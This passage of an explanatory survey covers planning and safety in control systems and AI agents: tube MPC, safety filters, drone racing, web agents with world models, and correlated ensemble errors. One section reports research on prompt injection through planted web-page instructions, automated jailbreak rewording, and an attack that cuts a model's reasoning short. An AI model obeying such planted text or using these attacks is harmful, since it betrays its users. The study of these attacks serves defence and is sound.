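With bumps of at most 0.1, the real lean stays within 0.2 of the plan, as calculated earlier, and this band around the plan is called the tube. To keep the real lean below 1, the controller plans as if the limit were 0.8. The correction can use up to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the motors' 0.3, which leaves 0.16 for the plan. That is just enough to hold a planned lean of 0.8, which would otherwise grow by 0.16 at each step.

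The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. Suppose the plan holds the lean at 0.8, but the bumps are really 0.15, which is 0.05 above the bound, and always in the same direction. The real lean goes to 0.95 and then to 1.03, which breaks the limit. The correction needed is now more than the motors can deliver, so they run at full power while the lean keeps growing, to 1.08, 1.15 and 1.23. After ten steps the lean is 1.9 and the machine has fallen.

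Assuming much larger bumps widens the tube and leaves less room to plan in. If the robot has to allow for bumps of 0.5, the tube is 1 wide on each side and no plan fits. A better model allows a narrower tube. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) approximates a data centre's power use with straight-line formulas, whose errors set the width of its tube. Replacing one formula for all workloads with eight, each for part of the range, reduced the average error from 6,050 watts to 425.

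Engineers can often use physics or careful measurement to justify a bound on the error of a model with few variables. A neural network's errors on recorded data don't bound its error once the planner leaves the range of those data.

### Filtering the actions of a trained policy

Hansen and colleagues warn that handing a physical robot to a learned model can end in catastrophe without additional safety checks. A *predictive safety filter* is one such check. The policy proposes an action a, and the filter looks for the plan whose first action is closest to it:

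minimise ‖u₀ − a‖²

subject to the same model, constraints and safe final set as before. If the proposal is the start of some safe plan, the smallest distance is zero and the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest action that still leaves a safe way to continue. If the optimiser finds no plan, the agent carries on with the last safe plan it had.

In the earlier stairs example, the robot makes ten decisions a second, and its policy always drives on at 2 metres per second. At 2.3 metres from the edge, one more step leaves 2.1 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the filter does nothing. At 2.1 metres, another step would leave 1.9 metres, which is too little, so the filter brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the edge.

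The filter doesn't depend on the policy's purpose, so engineers can put the same filter around different policies. It does need a correct model, an accurate position and a safe place to end up. For example, if the map shows the edge 20 centimetres too far away, the filter will let the robot fall.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a simpler check used at Google. Every five minutes, a neural network in the cloud picks new cooling settings for a data centre. It discards low-confidence actions, and the local control system checks the rest against its own fixed limits. Operators can switch back to the ordinary rules at any time. The checks do not predict whether the system can be kept safe after an action, but they may well be enough in a building that changes slowly and has a working older system to return to.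 Google put the average energy saving at around 30%, but the account does not describe how the comparison with earlier operation handled differences in weather or load.

### Three hours of practice in a data centre

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google experiment in much more detail. The experiment used MPC to control the fans and water valves of several dozen cooling units on one large server floor, with the aim of keeping temperature and air pressure near their targets while using little power and water.

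The model was a set of linear formulas that predicted each sensor's reading from data on nearby sensors and cooling units over the previous two and a half minutes. To collect training data, the system let every fan and valve setting drift at random for three hours, within a known safe range and with a cap on each change. It then planned all the settings together, carried out the first step, and replanned every 30 seconds.

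A controller whose model was trained on a week of ordinary records cost 7% more to run, under comparable conditions, than one whose model was trained on three hours of this practice, despite having 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept everything so steady that their records held little information about what would happen if someone changed a valve. A third model, trained on three hours of data from a controller that always did what looked best at the time, cost 27% more. These differences are based on about one day of operation per model.

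The baseline was the existing set of local controllers, each of which adjusted one cooling unit in response to its own errors, without a model. Lazic and colleagues ran MPC with the same targets for one day and compared it with a week of the old system:

| Conditions | Local controllers | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler water, lower server load | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Warmer water, lower server load | 107.9 | 104.9 |
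| Cooler water, higher server load | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Warmer water, higher server load | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The numbers are costs in the controller's own units, for the roughly 74% of the data in which temperature and pressure were close to target. MPC reduced the monetary cost by 6%, or by about 9% when it directly controlled the air reaching the servers. The old controllers were cheaper in the easiest conditions and kept the temperature closer to its target.

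This is good evidence that a crude model with frequent replanning can run a real plant. Conditions were favourable, though, because temperatures along the racks respond slowly, which gave the system time to detect and correct a mistake.

### Why a trained policy won at drone racing

A racing drone has no such time. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two forms of MPC with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One MPC controller tracked a trajectory that a computer had spent hours optimising, with a set position for every moment. The other followed a path without a fixed schedule. All three methods relied on the same simple model of the drone, either for planning or for training. Each entry gives the success rate and the average lap time:

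| Test | MPC, fixed schedule | MPC, path only | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The simulated tests started from 50 random positions and included a 40-millisecond delay. Even the simple simulator varied the drone's thrust and drag, which is why the scheduled controller often crashed there too.

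Song and colleagues traced reinforcement learning's advantage to its objective rather than its optimiser. They first trained a policy on the MPC controller's own objective, staying close to the scheduled trajectory. The policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, and both did badly in the realistic simulator. They then trained two policies with the same algorithm and without varying the drone's properties. The policy rewarded for keeping to the schedule failed in the realistic simulator, while the one rewarded for getting closer to the next gate passed every gate.

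The fastest possible trajectory uses full thrust all the way round, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. The controller still steers toward the position scheduled for that moment, sometimes through the edge of a gate. A policy rewarded for progress doesn't follow a schedule. It also learned to assign low value to positions near the gate's edge, so it flew with more clearance.

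In tube MPC terms, the scheduled controller's plan used the motors' full capacity, leaving none for corrections. Earlier researchers had flown the same kind of controller with a lower cap on planned thrust. It succeeded every time but took 6.12 seconds a lap. MPC with a reserve was therefore slower but more reliable than the trained policy, which took 5.35 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time, so the better choice depends on how serious a crash would be.

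The policy later made five flights of three laps each on a more powerful drone and completed every lap, even on the flight with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. Fifteen successful laps are still compatible with a true success rate of 78%. The policy also beat three champion human pilots in time trials. In all these flights, cameras around the arena gave the policy an almost perfect measurement of its position, which a drone outdoors would not have.

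### Houses and walking robots

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for one month in an occupied house in a cold climate. They estimate that setting up reinforcement learning in another house would take about a third less engineering work than MPC. Reinforcement learning also had difficulties, including starting safely before it had learned anything and mismatches between the modelled states and actions and the real ones. One month per method in one house is too little evidence to determine which controls heating better.

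In legged robots, MPC often has trouble with ground contact. Many controllers fix in advance when each foot will land so that they can solve the rest of the problem in time. On uneven ground, a foot lands early or late, and the plan is wrong when accuracy matters most. *Residual MPC* (2025) reports that an MPC controller for a humanoid quickly failed on such ground for this reason. The robot crossed the ground after a trained network was added to adjust the controller's commands 100 times a second. The network adjusted the ankles most, just as the feet touched down or lifted off.

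*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) compared trained policies with MPC for choosing where to step. On ascending stairs, the policies succeeded in 81.5% to 95.5% of attempts, depending on the policy and test setting, while MPC succeeded in 56% to 72.5%. After a hard collision between foot and obstacle, the robot fell within two seconds 53% of the time with MPC and 28% with the better policy. These comparisons appear to come from simulation, although the policies also recovered from disturbances on the physical robot. However, a policy could get stuck between obstacles and step in place.

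A trained policy does not always outperform MPC on hardware. The policy in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reached 0.18 metres per second on smooth concrete, compared with a reported 0.25 for MPC on the same robot, although the policy could walk on more kinds of surface. It also depended on its simulator as much as MPC depends on its model. Policies trained without simulating the slack in the robot's joints were brittle on the real robot.

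Several recent systems use both methods. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), a trained policy makes the high-level decisions and MPC computes the movements to carry them out. In tests on flat ground, the combination transferred from simulation to real robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms without further training. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses MPC only during training, to generate good actions for a camera-guided policy to imitate. The trained robot doesn't need to plan, so it avoids the computation and precise state estimate that planning requires. However, like a Dreamer agent, it acts without checking its actions first.

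## Language agents that predict the results of their actions

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as clicks in a browser or commands to other software. Unlike a racing drone, it often has seconds or even minutes to decide. But on a live system, it cannot try out a purchase, message or deletion without carrying it out.

### Real search on copies of websites

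Koh and colleagues let a web agent backtrack through copies of real sites to measure what it gains from testing actions safely. The agent tries up to five actions from the most promising page found so far, and stops searching when a page scores high enough or after 20 pages. Each score is the average of 20 judgements by a language model, which rates the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0).

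This search also raised the success rate on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The rates are low partly because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could take only five actions per task.

More search helped. On 200 of the visual tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 32.0% when it could examine 5 pages per decision and 37.0% when it could examine 20. The quality of the judgements mattered about as much. The rate fell to 28.5% with one judgement per page instead of 20, and rose to 43.5% with a perfect judge. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that search works best where something can reliably check the result. Unit tests do this for code, but few websites offer such a check.

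### Describing outcomes instead of trying them

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, replaced the trial with a prediction. Their system, WebDreamer, uses a language model as its world model:

1. The language model looks at the current page and proposes several actions, then drops those that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of what would change on the page.
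3. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action on the predicted page and describes that result too.
4. It scores each imagined future as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages the scores over several simulations.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, observes the real page and starts again.

A language agent can use the model-predictive control loop, predicting the results of its actions with sentences instead of equations. Suppose a customer wants to change the delivery address on an order, and the page has two buttons, "Edit order" and "Cancel and reorder". Three simulations of the first button score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.67. Three simulations of the second score 0, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.17, so the agent clicks "Edit order". The method fails if the language model wrongly predicts that "Cancel and reorder" opens a confirmation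 page. The agent may then click it and learn from the next page that the order has been cancelled.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, trained a separate world model to make the predictions. They recorded about 14,000 steps that an agent took on WebArena's sites. A program compared the page before and after each step, and a language model turned the differences into a short description. The world model learned to predict that description from the current page and the action. Predicting the description works better than predicting the whole next page, most of which stays the same.

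The table compares both systems with agents that act directly and with Koh and colleagues' real search. All used GPT-4o to choose actions.

| Test | No lookahead | Predicted outcomes | Real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of sites, 233 visual tasks (WebDreamer) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Copies of sites, 812 WebArena tasks (trained model) | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Live sites, 100 tasks (WebDreamer) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
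| Live sites, 104 tasks (WebDreamer) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

WebDreamer completed 14 more visual tasks than the agent without lookahead, and real search completed six more than WebDreamer. In the WebArena row, real search was added to a stronger agent, which scored 15.0% without it, so both methods added about four percentage points. In the second live test, the difference was only five tasks.

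Prediction is also much faster and cheaper than real search. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the agent without lookahead, while real search took nine to twelve times as long. On a classified-ads site, WebDreamer took about three minutes per task and real search took about twelve and a half. Chae and colleagues found that their system was 5.3 times faster and 6.8 times cheaper than real search.

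These tests counted completed tasks, not mistaken purchases or deletions, so they are only indirect evidence that prediction prevents irreversible errors.

### How good are the predictions?

The gains depend on the predictions themselves, not only on comparing several actions. When Gu and colleagues had the language model score each action without describing its outcome, most of the improvement disappeared. Chae and colleagues found the same on 200 tasks. Their agent succeeded 22.0% of the time with the trained world model and 18.0% without predictions. When an untrained language model made the predictions instead, the agent succeeded 17.5% of the time, no better than without them.

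Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 of their model's faulty predictions by type. Of these, 42% included something that should not have been there, such as a product the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a page element works, for example by not accounting for the need to clear old text from a search box first. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

Studies differ on how well general language models predict the result of a single action. Chae and colleagues showed four models a page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages came next. The models were right 55% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than chance. In a test of the same design in *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 81% of the time. The two tests used different pages, so neither result is a general measure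 of the model's ability.

Predicting more steps ahead is harder. WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps it still beat the agent without lookahead, but by less, because the language model repeatedly hallucinated useful buttons that were not on the predicted page. Every option then seemed to lead to success, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

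Mei and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the language model instructions for the particular software. Their system, R-WoM, looks up relevant tutorials before it predicts, and it ranks the imagined futures against each other instead of scoring each one alone. They tested it on 87 desktop tasks and 113 web tasks for which tutorials existed. These are the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged over three runs:

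| Method | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials, no prediction | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Prediction only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Both (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

An agent that only read the tutorials came within two points of R-WoM on the web tasks, but on the desktop tasks, combining tutorials with prediction worked far better than using either alone. Tutorials also let the agent usefully predict further ahead, and R-WoM did best when it predicted about three steps.

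For desktop tasks that had no tutorials, Mei and colleagues generated guides from recordings of other tasks. With these guides, R-WoM raised success by about 3.5 points over the plain agent with each of three Claude models. WebDreamer, without guides, lowered success by 1.4 points with two of the models and raised it by half a point with the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prediction without knowledge of the specific software may therefore add little to an agent that is already fairly capable.

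### When the result depends on other people

A shop's software responds to a click according to fixed code, but when an agent emails a customer or bids in an auction, the result depends on other people's decisions, so the agent has to predict them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them out at the same time.

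The probability of a next board, given the agent's own orders, is

P(board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders) · P(board | all orders)

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. The second factor depends only on the rules. The first depends on the players, and language models estimated it badly. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the entire next board correctly 40.5% of the time when it saw everyone's orders, and 7.5% of the time when it saw only the agent's. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on recorded games, managed 65.1% and 20.8%. In phases where armies move and fight, its accuracy without the other players' orders was 1.8%.

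To see how this affects planning, Ni and colleagues had an existing Diplomacy program play one country for ten phases, with a language model predicting each new board. They then replayed the same orders in the real game engine, where the opponents responded to the true board. The program succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that count towards winning) as it started with.

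| Predicting model | Others' orders | Success in the model | Success in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | given | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | given | 55.6% | 50.6% |

The same program succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine. Part of its advantage was that it had the real board state before each decision, while the replayed orders could not adjust to anything unexpected. Even so, the gap between 83.6% and 39.8% is a serious reason to be wary of a language model's forecast of its own plan.

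In a second experiment, the agent observed the real board before each round of movement. It considered several sets of orders, had a trained language model predict the board after each, and picked the set with the best predicted board. When the model was given the other players' orders, considering more candidates brought more supply centres, and with ten candidates the agent did nearly as well using the model as using the engine. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not. This is the model exploitation described earlier, with a language model as the world model.

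Larger models, longer game histories and the messages that players exchange in some versions of the game all helped little. Asking Qwen3-8B to first predict the other players' orders raised its accuracy only from 20.8% to 22.9%. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible responses instead of a single forecast. The opponents in their experiments all followed one fixed policy, and people who adapt to the agent could well be harder to predict.

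The same predictions were more useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for one trained on 2,000 real games and 47.5% for one trained on 2,000 imagined games.

### Deciding when to simulate

Predicting the outcome of every click wastes time when the right click is obvious, and a bad prediction can lead the agent to reject a good action. Ideally, an agent would simulate only when the prediction might change its decision.

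Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to choose at each turn whether to write a new plan with predicted results, continue an existing plan or act directly. A version that had to plan at every turn was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the model that could choose, and generated 11% more reasoning text. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance, so the evidence for the reduction in text is stronger. Further training through trial and error made the plans longer but barely changed how often the model planned, and it still sometimes planned too much on simple tasks.

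This shows that a model can learn to skip some planning without an obvious loss. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the model planned on the turns where planning would have helped most. Their tasks involved mathematics, science, tables and online search, where a wrong step wastes time but seldom does lasting damage. An agent that handles payments needs a different rule, because a rare error can outweigh all the time saved by skipping planning.

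Planning a whole task in advance can make an agent perform worse. Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, tested agents on 24 tasks that each required several online tools. Some agents first rehearsed the whole task with a language model that simulated the tools' replies, then carried out the finished plan. They filled in the tools' settings more accurately than an ordinary agent, scoring 40% to 66% instead of 31%, and none of their tool calls failed. But their score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8% to between 31% and 39%, and they used up to six times as much text. The ordinary agent saw each real reply before choosing its next step, while the rehearsed agents could not revise their plans because Ganapavarapu and Patel had left that step out to save money. The lost feedback probably explains much of the drop.

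An agent can also learn to sound as if it is looking ahead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that a small language model trained on examples of foresight copied their form while its predictions stayed unreliable. They had more success when they first trained it on many recorded runs with summaries of what happened next. In the final stage, the model states its probability of success, q, and earns a reward of

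I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that states 0.9 earns 0.99 for a success and −0.81 for a failure. One that states 0.5 earns 0.75 or −0.25. For a given chance of success, the model earns most on average by stating that chance honestly.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and may use it to compare options or predict consequences. This uses computation before a decision, as search does. Unlike search in a simulator, it produces no new observations, so it helps when the model already has the information it needs but might otherwise misuse it.

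Attacks on agents often fit that description. For example, a web page can contain text that looks like an instruction to the agent, and the agent has to recognise that its user did not write it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. The models had not been trained against these particular attacks.

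Longer reasoning usually helped a great deal where the rules were clear. In one test, a model had to answer a question using a web page that also contained planted instructions to output a certain word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The attack success rate also tended towards zero on arithmetic problems with misleading text inserted, though sometimes only after an initial rise, because a model that hardly reasons may also fail to follow the attacker's pattern. Attackers who could optimise the model's internal inputs directly, which ordinary users cannot do, remained quite effective at the amounts of reasoning tested.

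When the requests were for harmful information, longer reasoning improved resistance to a standard collection of known attacks. It helped little or not at all against an automated attacker that could keep rewording a request, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear rules, which longer reasoning does not clarify. Once the attacker removes the stated bad purpose, the request may no longer break the model's policy, even if the answer would still serve that purpose.

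Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. Doubling the attacker's effort is a real gain, but persistent attackers can still succeed. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

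Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. One attack caused the model to reason less, which made it easier to mislead, and it worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator can watch for unusually short reasoning, but cannot assume that a model set to reason for longer will always do so.

Both models date from 2024. The web-page test used only a request for a harmless word, so it did not measure whether longer reasoning stops an agent from forwarding a private email to an attacker.

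### Snapshots, dry runs and undo

An agent does not need to predict an action's result if engineers can make the action safe to try. Koh and colleagues suggest that programming and spreadsheets are well suited to search with real actions, because the agent can undo or reset its changes.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a computer, a set of files or a database. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent can copy the database, try three rules for spotting duplicates, see which records each rule deletes and restore the copy after every attempt. The database software computes each result exactly, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a prediction that could be too optimistic. Engineers must first disconnect the copy from the outside world, because if it can still send email, every trial may tell real customers that their accounts are closed.

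In a *dry run*, a program reports what a command would do without carrying it out. For example, many tools can list the files they would delete. A dry run covers only the effects that its programmers thought to include, and the situation can change before the real command runs.

*Undo* comes after a real action. Restoring a file from the recycle bin reverses a deletion almost completely. Other forms only compensate for what happened. For example, a refund returns the money for a cancelled flight, but the fare may have risen since. Restoring yesterday's copy of a shared database removes the agent's mistake, but also everything that colleagues entered today.

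None of these methods can make someone forget a message they have read, make a leaked password secret again, recall a parcel delivered to the wrong address, or undo what other people did in response before anyone noticed the mistake.

Many tasks consist mostly of reversible steps, which lets an agent combine real search with prediction. When booking a flight, it can compare fares, open several pages and fill in forms, going back whenever an option looks poor. It needs a prediction, or a person's approval, only for the payment. Even this search can affect others if the site holds a seat while the agent decides.

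The agent also has to know which steps are reversible. Mistakes about this are more likely to cause harm when the agent searches, because search tries many actions. Suppose a filter blocks irreversible actions but misses 1% of them. If an agent without search attempts one such action, the action has a 1% chance of taking effect. If a search attempts 20, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes effect is 18%.

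## Ensembles of models and policies

A web agent that relies on one model's prediction has nothing to check it against. An ensemble of separately trained models or policies gives the agent several outputs to combine or compare. If the members make different mistakes, a majority vote can correct a member that is wrong, and disagreement can be a sign that the outputs are unreliable. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistakes takes more compute than a single model and adds very little.

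### Making the members different

Two networks that start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order end up the same. The simplest way to make them differ is to start each from its own random weights. Training then usually produces networks that fit the data about equally well but give different answers on other inputs.

Engineers can also give each member its own sample of the data. In *bootstrap* sampling, each member gets N records drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available, so a typical sample omits about 37% of the records. Members can also have different architectures or come from different companies.

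Ensemble members that diverge only during fine-tuning can share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a language model's answers. They pretrained five networks of each size from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. When the researchers used one model to select the highest-scoring answer from many, models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower.

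### Averaging, voting and disagreement

Averaging works well for numerical predictions. If M members make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is smaller by a factor of √M. Averaging can therefore reduce model exploitation. In the earlier example of a robot choosing between familiar and unfamiliar plans, averaging five independent models would lower the best unfamiliar plan's score from about 0.65 to about 0.51, so the robot would choose a familiar plan, worth 0.6.

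Averaging actions is riskier. If one policy steers left round a table and another steers right, the average of their actions leads into the table. Voting avoids this by choosing an action that at least one policy produced.

The third use is to measure disagreement. Suppose member m predicts a mean outcome μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ is the average of the means. The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is

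(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The first term is the noise that the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance between members, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as a standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Two surfaces can have the same total for opposite reasons. Here five models predict how far a robot will move after one command:

| Surface | Predicted means (cm) | Predicted noise (cm²) | Disagreement (cm²) |
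|---|---|---|---|
| Polished wood, familiar | 8.9, 9, 9, 9, 9.1 | 9 | 0.004 |
| Carpet, never tried | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 8 |

Practice would reduce only the disagreement between the ensemble's members, so a robot that practiced wherever total variance was high would waste as much time on the wood as it spent usefully on the carpet.

With an ensemble of policies, an agent can compare proposed actions instead of predicted states. One measure in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is the average difference between the action sequences that the members generate.

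### PETS: planning with five models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined these ideas in PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling):

1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records the transitions.
2. It trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state.
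3. To test an action sequence, it places 20 simulated copies of itself in the current state and spreads them across the five networks.
4. At each step, a copy's network predicts a range of next states, and the copy moves to one drawn at random from that range.
5. The sequence's score is the average total reward of the 20 copies. The agent refines the best sequences with the cross-entropy method, carries out the first action and plans again.
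6. After each trial, it adds the new records and retrains the networks.

In one version, each copy keeps the same network for the whole plan. The spread among copies that share a network then measures noise, and the spread between the networks' averages measures disagreement, so the agent can tell noise from disagreement many steps ahead.

PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials on each of four simulated tasks. On one of them, a two-legged runner, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and eight times less than a more efficient model-free method. Chua and colleagues also tested simpler versions. The full version, an ensemble of networks that predicted noise, generally did best, followed by a single network that predicted noise, an ensemble that did not, and a single network that did not. Predicting noise therefore helped more than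 using several networks.

These results are evidence of fast learning, but not of caution. Suppose four networks predict that a route ends at the dock, worth 1, and the fifth predicts a fall, worth −1. PETS averages these values to 0.6, so it prefers this route to a safe one worth 0.5, even though the fifth network may be right. A planner can instead subtract a penalty for disagreement among the networks, which the next section covers.

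### Disagreement in current world models

Newer systems often save computation by giving one shared network several outputs, called heads. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains five heads, each on its own bootstrap sample, for simulated robots, including a four-legged one. The system stops an imagined run when the variance between the heads passes a fixed threshold. Runs can therefore be longer where the model is reliable, whereas MBPO uses short branches.

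Ensemble heads that share most of a network also share many of its errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared an ensemble of this kind, released for a robot world model, with separately trained models. Separate training halved the overconfidence, but at 100 steps ahead the models' predicted uncertainty was still too small by a factor of 5.2. The true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 15% of the time, compared with 68% for well-calibrated predictions.

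An agent can use disagreement between models even when its scale is wrong, as long as it is higher where errors are larger. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on five models that differed in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 for actions like those of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 for random actions. This is a serious weakness if a planner relies on disagreement to detect errors, because planners evaluate actions that the policy would not take.

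Ensembles of latent models can agree on a wrong prediction because their members often share an encoder. If the encoder maps a glass door to the same latent state as an open doorway, every member will predict that the robot can drive through. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers usually take agreement about the next latent state as evidence that the model matches the real environment.

### Why voting needs independent errors

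Suppose five members each choose the wrong action 10% of the time, and the agent follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Suppose an ensemble of five members decides by majority vote, and each member is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors always coincide, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. Even occasional shared errors remove much of the benefit of voting. If all five are wrong in the same 5% of situations and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time. Adding members that share those errors cannot bring the rate below 5%.

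In the classic test of independence, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 tests, and then all of them ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

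Knight and Leveson had carefully revised the specification, and they did not think it caused the shared faults they examined. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working separately made mistakes in the same places.

Shared faults also limit systems that stop when their members disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if two programs gave different results. Such a system is safe against a fault in one program, but not against a fault that both programs share.

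In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

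Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. One program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. It failed 10,469 times, but two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because many programs had the same fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where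 voting would have been most useful.

### Language models share mistakes

Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

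Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. (Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed.) With k members and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

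n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine models and ρ = 0.39, n is about 2.2 votes. With an unlimited number of such models, n would be only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

The same formula implies that ensembles help even less in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

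The next table compares majority votes with the best member of each panel. The first three rows come from Kohli's language tests, and the last from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
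| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

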